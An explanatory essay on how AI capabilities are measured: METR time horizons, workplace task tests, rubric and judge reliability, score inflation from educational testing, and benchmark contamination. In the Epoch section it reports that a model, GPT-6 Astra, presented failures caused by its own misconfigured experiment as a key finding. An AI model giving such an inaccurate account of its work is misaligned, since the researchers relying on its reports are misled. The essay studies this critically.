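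The same method allows a milder reading of the 0.42 correlation. In that study the variance between pupils was 0.84, and the variance from pupils doing better under one method than another was 0.14. Most of the remaining variance involved the choice of task. With very many tasks that part would average out, and the correlation between methods would rise to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.14), or about 0.86. This extrapolates a long way from two tasks, and the figure for the short questions alone would probably be lower, because the notebooks and observers pull the average up. Still, the data suggest that short questions, which poorly predict how a pupil will do on one particular task, predict much better how the pupil will do over many.

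Shavelson and colleagues also had 26 pupils repeat two tasks five months apart. Stable differences between pupils accounted for only 4% of the variance, and 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. This complicates the larger studies, in which every pupil tried each task once. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* acknowledges that such a design cannot distinguish a pupil who is consistently bad at circuits from one who only did badly on them that day.

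AI testers can easily separate the effect of the choice of task from the effect of chance, because they can give a model the same task again with no memory of its first attempt. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The choice of task therefore matters far more than chance. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, testing it on 12 tasks six times each gives a success rate with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and running the same 12 tasks a thousand times each would barely reduce it. Testing it on 24 tasks three times each takes the same 72 runs and gives a standard error of 9 points.

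Those margins apply to a claim about one model's level. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is a claim about level. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the task's length and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

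P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Somebody familiar with the code might need much less time.

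The time-horizon measure depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It used item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Outside that range, human time was a fairly good guide to difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

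METR has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more for long horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

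Adding longer tasks is expensive. If METR had two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, it would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, which is more than a year and a half of a full-time job. Writing the tasks would add to the cost.

The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every horizon by about the same amount, so it does not change the doubling time.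 The doubling time would also be wrong, however, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

METR published new measurements in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. A program can't check whether a research direction is worth pursuing the way it can check whether code works.

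Two of the open-ended tasks show the problem. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, yet rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, and they depend on where one organisation's staff set the bar.

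Commentators disagree about how far time horizons measured on checkable tasks apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from errors in estimating the METR-style figures from a general index of benchmark results. Employees may also give models their messier problems. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

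### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models must find the relevant background and use tools, and people mark the results against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

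In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None produced work that met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's tasks all come from one workplace. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released the same month, has 206 professional tasks across 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. Specialist suppliers helped to write them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but call Astra bad at software engineering. Part of that contrast may come from which tasks the suppliers happened to write, because models can rank differently on different small sets of tasks even with perfect marking. At a variance ratio of four to one, five tasks give a coefficient of 0.56, about 19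 tasks (the average per field) give 0.83, and all 206 give 0.98. The overall ranking on GDPx should therefore be steadier than the ranking within law or biology.

The overall ranking still applies only to the fields that GDPx covers. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A high score on GDPx is therefore weak evidence about office work in general.

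Epoch's choice of tasks has the opposite effect. Its staff dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but it means 65% does not estimate the share of Epoch's work that models can do.

### Scoring open-ended work

A model that meets 65% of the rubric may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. They add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Even a model with a much higher score can produce few usable results. If a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently, only 36% of its outputs meet all 20.

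A related weakness of automatic marking is that code can pass every test and still be unusable because, for example, nobody else can follow it. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests mark it. The automatic score may be enough for a user who needs only the program's output, but not for a team that must maintain the code.

Differences between markers can make scores inconsistent, but they contributed almost nothing to the variance in any of the five groups in the table. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that one well-trained marker may be enough. Those markers used detailed rubrics or checked off steps, such as the 36 in the longest of the riflemen's tasks. Markers may not agree as closely on whether a research plan is promising.

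Raw agreement is a misleading way to check. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of outputs. Even if they decided at random they would agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for two graders, takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement expected by chance p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If these graders agree on 85% of outputs, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate various problems, so the proportion in the whole field may differ.

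Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge because it can mark thousands of long outputs cheaply. A model judge may be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for instance if it always gives longer answers a higher mark. Two copies of such a judge would agree about nearly everything, so agreement between judges is no substitute for having people mark a sample of the same outputs. Fixed marking rules can also give wrong results. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

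Caban proposes that these faults multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the judge 75%, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. The warning is sensible, but the number means little because nobody knows how to measure validity as a percentage. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound and could not estimate the judge's share for any of the five benchmark configurations examined.

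### Errors over many steps

Multiplication is also the usual explanation for why models fail at long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99, it completes the whole task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the probability to 0.999 increases that to 90%. Correcting mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. A model that errs on one step in 100 but corrects nine in ten of its errors also succeeds 90% of the time.

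METR's repeated runs suggest that this account is incomplete. If every step carried the same small, independent risk, a model would have a roughly even chance of completing each task near its horizon. It would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64, and fail in all six on about as many. The GPT-5 agent either succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six on about two-thirds of such tasks. Most of its failures must have had a cause specific to the task that recurred across runs, such as a missing skill or a mistaken approach, so running the task again would not have helped.

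One of Epoch's tasks shows how an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues describe both faults. The misreporting is worse, because a researcher who noticed that the set-up had caused the missing answers could have raised the limit and started again.

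### Finding the cause of a failure

Without a record of what the model did, a tester could not have identified either fault from the score. Failure on an integrated task shows only that something went wrong. In the medical example with four independent abilities at 90% each, each ability fails in about 29% of the failed consultations, so a failure gives no reason to suspect one more than another. The cause may also be outside the model. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats the test-taker in such tasks as the model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, because the scaffold contributes substantially to the result.

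When a model fails a task that requires several abilities, testers can narrow down the cause by supplying one part of the task and leaving the rest. For example, if a candidate fails a language exam that involves writing an essay about a lecture, the examiner could provide a transcript. If the essay improves, the difficulty was listening. CyBench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, lets testers make a similar comparison by scoring a model without guidance, with the challenge broken into subtasks, or by how many subtasks it completes. A model that succeeds only with the subtasks laid out probably has the technical skills but cannot plan the attack.

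Component tests are the better choice when the goal is to learn what to fix, and they sometimes predict integrated performance better than integrated tasks do. In the worked case with a variance ratio of four to one, a score on ten integrated tasks correlates at √0.71, or about 0.85, with ability across all such tasks. For a single integrated task, the correlation is only 0.45. A component test with thousands of short items has almost no sampling error, so it predicts better than the ten tasks whenever the abilities it measures correlate above 0.85 with integrated performance. An evaluator who can run only one integrated task would often get a better prediction from the short items.

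The evaluator must know how scores on component tests correlate with scores on integrated tasks, and can learn this only by giving a range of models both kinds of test. The correlation may also change with the next generation of models, particularly if developers train them on short questions. A reasonable compromise is to use component tests for routine comparisons and to repeat a few dozen integrated tasks often enough to see whether the correlation still holds.

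Some tasks are too hard for every current model. If every model scores zero on a year-long research project, the results do not distinguish a model that lacks one necessary skill from one that lacks them all. Separate tests of planning, coding and interpreting results can show how close each model is to completing the project. This matters most when completing a task would be dangerous and the tester wants a warning before any model succeeds.

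## Unpredictable items and score inflation

A developer who knows what such component tests look like can train a model for them, which may raise the model's scores without bringing it any closer to completing the project. In educational testing, E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, warned in 1951 that the behaviour a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction" (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). The result is *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger than the improvement in the domain warrants. Koretz argues that sampling a domain thinly becomes dangerous when people have a strong reason to raise the score and can predict what the sample will contain.

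### What makes an item predictable

Items are predictable when exploitable features of their content or style recur from one version of a test to the next. Koretz considers a recurring feature exploitable if preparing for it raises scores on the test more than it would raise scores on items drawn at random from all the questions the tester would accept as fair. Addition recurs in every arithmetic test, but preparing for it requires learning to add, so testers have no reason to avoid it.

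New York State expected eighth-graders to apply percentages to tax, interest, sale prices, commission and tips. Over five years, 12 items tested this skill, and 11 of them gave an amount and a percentage and asked for either the product or the new total. A pupil could answer these by memorizing two procedures and a few key words, such as "total", that show which one to use. In seventh grade, four of five items on scientific notation listed four numbers like 3.2 × 10⁶ and asked for the largest. A pupil could answer these correctly by picking the largest exponent, and using the number in front to break a tie, without understanding what either number means.

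New York released these items only after using them, so they were secret on the day of the exam but still predictable. A test can also be published without becoming predictable. For example, a tester could publish a program that generates problems multiplying two random six-digit numbers. Pupils who had read the program would still have to learn long multiplication to solve the problems without a calculator.

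New or randomly chosen items can still be predictable. A scientific notation question may use numbers that no exam has used before, but test-takers can still answer it with the recipe. Drawing 12 questions at random from a bank of 1,000 doesn't help if all 1,000 fit the two percentage recipes. Difficulty is also separate from unpredictability. If the magazine that tests its interns' vocabulary asked for *vilipend* every year, the word would be very hard, but every applicant could look it up beforehand. Asking whether a teaspoon is longer than a broom is easy, but if the objects change every time, the only way to prepare is to know how big things are.

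### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz and Béguin leave cheating aside and describe two kinds of preparation that can inflate scores. The first, *reallocation*, means shifting teaching time towards content the test emphasises. This can be good teaching if the emphasised content is also the most important, but it inflates scores when the neglected content matters to the conclusions people draw from them.

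The other is *coaching*, which concentrates on details that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the scores. Some are details of content. For example, a commercial guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade exam points out that questions often rely on the fact that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. This fact is part of geometry, but the examiners could have chosen many others instead, so a pupil who has learned only this one looks better at geometry than they are.

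Coaching can also exploit the style of an item. Pythagoras's theorem gives the long side of a right-angled triangle from the two short ones, which normally involves taking a square root. Pupils can't do this by hand, so item writers choose triangles with whole-number sides. The same guide tells pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has memorised these can answer the usual questions without knowing the theorem, but is stuck when the short sides are 5 and 7 and the answer is √74, or about 8.6.

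Marking schemes offer similar opportunities. In a study that Koretz and Béguin cite, a teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

The two kinds of preparation do different damage. After reallocation, the score on each part of the test can still be accurate, and the error comes from treating the total as a measure of the whole domain. Coaching makes the scores on the individual parts wrong as well. If λᵢ is the test weight of part i and wᵢ its inference weight, and the score is a weighted average, then

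inflation = Σ λᵢaᵢ − Σ wᵢgᵢ

where aᵢ is the gain that the test shows on part i and gᵢ is the real gain. The two gains are equal unless there has been coaching.

In the earlier medical benchmark, facts had a test weight of 0.7 and an inference weight of 0.25. Suppose the model's performance on facts rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| What happens | Rise in score | Rise in domain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
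| Facts improve by 0.4, the rest stay the same | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Facts improve by 0.4, each other part falls by 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Facts seem to improve by 0.4, but half of that is coaching | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| All four parts improve by 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, the model knows more medicine and nobody has cheated or used a trick, but almost two-thirds of the rise in its score is inflation.

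### How far school scores outran learning

Researchers usually detect score inflation by comparing a test that matters to schools with an *audit test*, a second test of roughly the same domain that nobody has much reason to prepare for. In the United States, the audit test is most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). If pupils have learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests.

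In 1991, Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard reported what Koretz calls the first empirical study of score inflation, an experiment in one school district that had changed its testing programme four years earlier. They found that third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half an academic year. Teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal penalties.

Kentucky attached rewards and penalties to its state test in the early 1990s. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Differences in content probably don't explain the gap, because the legislature had required the state test to follow NAEP's frameworks. The state test consisted mainly of written answers and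 the performance tasks that reformers favoured, but this format did not prevent score inflation.

New York's case was more extreme. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* that average scores on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores rose in a four-year period that included those three years. The state's education commissioner and the head of its board of regents publicly conceded that the results were misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

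Score trends on two tests can also differ for reasons other than inflation. Koretz notes that in the 1970s, when little depended on the results, Iowa eighth-graders' scores fell nearly twice as fast on one test as the same cohorts' scores did on a related test a year later. Scores that rise twice as fast on a state test as on NAEP are therefore weak evidence of inflation. Gains four or seven times as large are much harder to explain this way, as is a large gain on one test with none on the other. Koretz adds that such gaps are common across states but not universal.

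Scores can inflate without changing the rankings. In Kentucky, the correlation between the state test and the audit test stayed stable as scores inflated. If coaching adds ten points to every pupil's score, the average is ten points too high, but the order of the pupils and the correlation stay the same.

### Audit items and the need for surprise

NAEP covers only a few grades and doesn't run every year. Pupils may also not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed building the audit into the main test with *audit items*, which measure the same domain but lack the features people can prepare for. They call the result a self-monitoring assessment.

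A *content audit item* covers important material that the test usually leaves out. In four years, New York never tested its algebra standard on representing numerical information in arithmetic, algebra and graphs, but it tested a standard on angles and parallel lines six times. A question on the untested standard would show whether pupils had learned it anyway. A *style audit item* keeps the content but changes the presentation, for example by giving pupils a calculator and a right-angled triangle whose longest side is not a whole number.

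A lower score on the audit items is not enough to show inflation, because those items may be harder. Suppose pupils get 80% on the usual items and 65% on the audit items. If the gap was already 15 points in the test's first year, before anybody could prepare, it is not evidence of inflation. If the gap was 5 points that year, the other 10 points probably come from preparation.

Audit items included from the start provide the first-year comparison, but their designers have to guess which recurrences teachers will exploit. Designers who wait two or three years can base their audit items on the preparation guides, but by then nobody can measure what the gap would have been without coaching. They can only check whether it is larger where they would expect more coaching. Koretz and Béguin suggest using one set of audit items at the start and another later, if the test has room for both.

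Audit items also have to be unpredictable. Once teachers know that the triangle question will involve a calculator, they can coach for that too, and scores on it no longer give a fair comparison. Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating several sets of audit items from year to year, or giving the first set to only some of the pupils. Teachers also have less reason to coach for varied items, because each pattern seldom returns.

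### Three trials in New York

New York allowed Koretz and colleagues to try the idea on its mathematics tests for grades 4, 7 and 8. In one trial, they put six audit items into each version of a practice test the state used to try out new questions. In another, they put up to four into each version of the real exam. In the third, they used questions the state had added on standards it had never tested before.

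The trials started years after the exam did, so there was no first-year gap to compare with. The researchers looked instead at pupils who had finished up to three points below the pass mark the year before. Schools gain most from helping these pupils pass, and earlier research had found that teachers concentrate on them. If the audit items worked, these pupils should do unusually badly on them compared with the ordinary items.

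They did in all seven grade 4 versions of the test that were reliable enough to analyse, and the difference was significant at p < 0.001 in six of them. Both usable grade 7 versions showed the same pattern. The grade 8 results were mixed. One of the two real exam versions showed the effect and the other showed none, while the practice test gave no clear pattern.

Koretz and colleagues had to discard nearly half of the versions because the difference between the two scores was almost pure noise, as one would expect with four or six audit items per pupil. Some audit items also seem to have been too similar to the ordinary ones. In grade 8, the questions on untested standards revealed little, possibly because the state had by then made the rest of the exam less predictable too.

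The grade 4 finding has another possible explanation. When one set of items is harder than another, the gap in scores between them tends to be widest for middling pupils, even without coaching. Weak pupils might get 12% of the easier items right and 5% of the harder ones, and strong pupils 95% and 88%, a gap of 7 points for each group. Middling pupils might get 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. The grade 4 audit items were harder, and pupils just below a pass mark may well be near the middle. Koretz and colleagues adjusted for race, poverty and the make-up of each school, but apparently not for the previous year's score itself. Their trials show that audit items can be built into a test, but are much weaker evidence about how much inflation those items can detect.

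### Is lax security to blame?

Richard Phelps disputes the whole explanation. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, he argues that lax test security causes inflation, whatever the stakes, and that studies blaming high stakes have left out important variables. *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research*, a critical catalogue of researchers' claims to have been first, also disputes that the 1991 study was first. It cites mid-1980s work by John Cannell, who mainly blamed cheating, corruption and poor security.

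Phelps reasonably objects to the word "stakes", since the 1991 study was titled *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing* even though the district had no formal rewards or penalties. Koretz answers that perceived pressure is enough. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since teachers almost everywhere feel some pressure to raise scores.

Security explains less than Phelps claims, however. A stolen exam paper helps only with the questions in it, whereas coaching on style also helps with new questions of the same kind. Kentucky reused some of its test items, which allowed a partial comparison. If familiarity with particular questions were driving the gains, the schools that improved fastest should have done much better on reused items than on new ones. Koretz and Béguin report a modest difference of this sort in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading. Leaks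 may therefore have contributed, but they don't look like the main cause.

In New York, pupils could have exploited the percentage questions using only past papers, which the state itself published, so tighter security would not have prevented it. But Phelps's explanation and Koretz's can both be true, and an exam board would be wise to keep its papers secure as well as vary its questions.

### Training a model for a benchmark

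AI developers can do everything that the teachers did. A developer is reallocating if it buys more medical facts as training data because the benchmark is full of them. If most of a benchmark's emergencies involve chest pain, training on thousands of chest pain cases is coaching on a detail of content. The AIME mathematics competition has an equivalent of the 3:4:5 triangle, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model trained on thousands of such problems may learn to treat a fractional answer as a sign of error, which helps in the competition but is a bad habit in engineering.

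A teacher must notice a pattern in a test before coaching pupils on it, but a developer can inflate a model's scores unintentionally. Training strengthens whatever raises the score on the practice tasks, so if those tasks share a quirk with the benchmark, the model can learn the quirk without the developer knowing that it exists.

The comparison with schools is imperfect because a developer can add training on one subject without cutting training on others. A teacher who spends an extra hour on percentages has an hour less for something else, so reallocation often means that pupils learn less of the untested material. Adding training avoids the losses in the second row of the table, but the inflation in the first row remains.

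Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's can also produce real improvement. If people use a model to fix software bugs, training it on bug fixes prepares it for that work, even if the benchmark contains similar tasks. The improvement is real to the extent that it carries over to tasks in the same domain that lack the benchmark's recurring features.

Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark rises from 50% to 70% after such training. Before the training, the model also scored 50% on the tester's audit tasks, which use other programming languages, vaguer requests and messier code. If it now scores 66% on the audit tasks, most of the gain is real, but if it scores 52%, the model has mainly learned the benchmark. In the second case, the developer could still defend a narrower claim, such as that the model is better at fixing clearly described faults in one language, if fresh tasks of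 that kind confirm it.

Audit tasks need to differ from the original test in the features a model may have learned to exploit. GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match the style of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, can detect whether a model has memorised the old questions, but is less likely to detect whether it has learned their style, since the new questions share it.

### Tasks that are new to the developer

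In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, argues that a task can show that a system copes with the unfamiliar only if the task is new to the developer as well as to the system. Developers usually test a system on examples that they kept out of its training, but they still know what kind of problem is coming and can supply the necessary knowledge in advance, either as hand-written rules or as a mass of training data. The makers of a chess program, for example, know that it will play chess, even though it constantly meets positions that nobody has seen before. Chollet concludes that a high score on a familiar kind of task may tell us more about the developer's preparation than about the system. For the chess program, an unfamiliar task might be a game invented after the program was finished.

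This would be too strict as a rule for all tests. Patients have no reason to want a medical model whose developer didn't know it would give medical advice. The developer should know the domain, just as teachers should know the syllabus, and only the specific questions need to be unexpected. Chollet's demand fits the construct he wants to measure, which is how efficiently a system learns new skills. For that construct, knowledge the developer put in beforehand is a source of construct-irrelevant easiness, whereas in a medical exam it is part of what the examiner wants to measure.

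ARC-AGI-3 applies the idea to small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported at its launch in March 2026 that people could solve all of the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system that finished a game with many wasted moves would get little credit. A score below 1% is not the same as finishing fewer than 1% of the games. The figure predates the models of autumn 2026, so it doesn't show how well they play.

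No test can stay entirely new to developers after its first release. Developers now know that ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with hidden rules, and they can build thousands of their own for practice. They could also practise for the first ARC test, which used still puzzles on coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on held-back puzzles in December 2024, after training on most of the public training set. The rules allowed this, because Chollet had published the training puzzles to teach the format. But it is unclear how much of the score came from learning to solve unfamiliar problems and how much from learning what ARC puzzles tend to be like.

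The same doubt will apply to any high score on ARC-AGI-3 that follows heavy practice on games the developer made itself. Only the features of the hidden games that were missing from the practice games are unpredictable, and outsiders can't judge how much is new unless the developer describes its training. An audit item for ARC-AGI-3 would be a task outside the game format, such as working out how to use unfamiliar software without a manual.

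### What variety costs

Koretz gives several reasons why examiners use predictable items despite the trouble they cause. Adapting an old item is cheaper and quicker than inventing a new one, and teachers and parents protest when an important exam contains surprises. The technical reason is comparability, because the more this year's items resemble last year's, the more confidently an examiner can attribute a change in scores to a change in the pupils.

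Most large testing programmes make that comparison by repeating a few *linking items* from one year to the next. If pupils do as well as last year's on the repeated items but worse on the rest of the paper, the examiners conclude that the rest was harder and adjust for it. The method fails when coaching has made the linking items easier. Suppose this year's pupils have learned no more mathematics than last year's, but coaching raises their success rate on the linking items from 60% to 70%. The examiners will report an improvement that did not happen. Keeping the linking items secret offers limited protection, because they are designed to resemble the rest of the test. Phelps's concern about security is still hard to dismiss, since the reported trend for a whole state can depend on a few repeated questions.

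More varied items would reduce this bias, but pupils' and schools' results would probably vary more from year to year. Koretz thinks this trade-off is worth considering, because the stability of a predictable test is partly an illusion. But Koretz and Béguin think making a whole test unpredictable is impractical, because it would require many new items that would be difficult to link. Critics including Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, raised technical objections to their proposal for adding audit items. The trials in New York confirmed that a test with room for only a few audit items measures inflation very imprecisely.

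The economist Derek Neal has suggested using a separate test for each purpose. One test, with items that vary freely, would only rank schools in a given year, and a second, more stable test would track pupils' progress. Koretz objects that this might double the time pupils spend on tests, and that schools might coach for the second test too. The first objection matters little for AI, where more testing mainly costs money. A public ranking of models could use entirely new items every month, as long as every model in the ranking answered the same ones.

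AI testers also have a better way to compare versions of a test, because they can give a new version to an old model. Suppose last year's model scored 70% on last year's version and its successor scores 74% on this year's. If the old model scores only 62% on the new version, the gain on the same items is 12 points, compared with 4 points across the two versions.

The old model's drop from 70% to 62% could mean that the new version is harder, or that training had inflated the model's earlier score. A third model whose training ended before anyone had written either version can help distinguish these explanations. If it scores 50% on the first version and 47% on the second, the new version is about 3 points harder, and the remaining 5 points of the old model's drop are probably inflation. Koretz and Béguin considered the same approach for schools, with pupils from another state in place of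 the third model. They expected that few schools would agree to take part and that many pupils would not bother with the harder questions.

The calculation assumes that the new version is harder by the same amount for every model. This assumption becomes less safe as the models differ more in ability, because an item that an old model fails may be trivial for a new one. Testers therefore need several old models of different ability, and they cannot make the comparison if the developers withdraw those models.

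## Memorised items and contaminated training data

Comparing old and new models can show that a score is inflated, but not why. One common suspicion is that the newer model's training data included the test questions. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Memorisation* is answering by recalling a stored item or answer instead of working it out. A contaminated model does not necessarily answer from memory, since it may not have retained the question or may be able to solve it without recall.

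Researchers define contamination differently. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as any leaked information that points to the correct answer to at least one item. By that definition, an encyclopedia article that answers a quiz question is contamination, although reading it is the normal way to learn the fact. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination by its effect on performance, regardless of what was in the training data. They call a model contaminated if its performance relative to other models is much better on a benchmark than on a similar one. A model that was trained on the whole test but retained none of it would therefore not count as contaminated.

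### Four things a model can store

In one problem from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The task is to calculate how many pages he writes in a year, which is 624. A model trained on this problem could have stored any of four things.

If a model stored the exact wording, it can recite the solution when it meets those words but fails when James is changed to Priya and the letters to reports. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of memory by training small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to their ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

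A model could instead have memorised the link between this situation and 624, whatever the wording. It would then be right about Priya's reports, but might still answer 624 if each report had four pages. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, warns testers against using famous items for this reason, even with small changes. One such item says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and asks what is too small. A model can still recall the answer if "trophy" is changed to "prize", because so much of the original remains.

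In a multiple-choice version, the model could have memorised only the answer string. It would then pick "624 pages" whatever the question, because that text was in its training data.

Finally, a model could have learned a pattern that a whole family of items shares. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on altered copies of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by the same amount on the half left out of the training. On TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, accuracy hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The TrueDetective result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on a test where guessing would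 give about 24%. A model so close to chance may be unable to show an improvement.

A model's use of memorised material is construct-irrelevant to the extent that it helps more on the test than on the rest of the domain. Remembering an item's wording, or the underlying item, is almost always construct-irrelevant by this standard, because hardly anybody will ask about James's letters again. Remembering an answer is harmless when the answer is simply a fact, such as the name of a capital city, but construct-irrelevant when the model uses it instead of reading the question. Remembering a pattern shared by a family of items is judged in the same way as coaching, by whether the pattern also holds outside the test.

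### A dose, a proof and a coding exercise

Suppose a medical exam asks for a single dose of paracetamol for a child who weighs 20 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, the answer is 300 mg. Examiners want candidates to recall the rule from memory. But a model that has memorised only "300 mg" would give the same dose to a 12 kg child, who should get 180 mg, so the tester can change the weight to check whether the model knows the rule. If a drug has one standard dose for all adults, this check isn't possible, but the memorised dose is then the knowledge the exam is meant to test, provided that the model can also give it when the question doesn't look like an exam.

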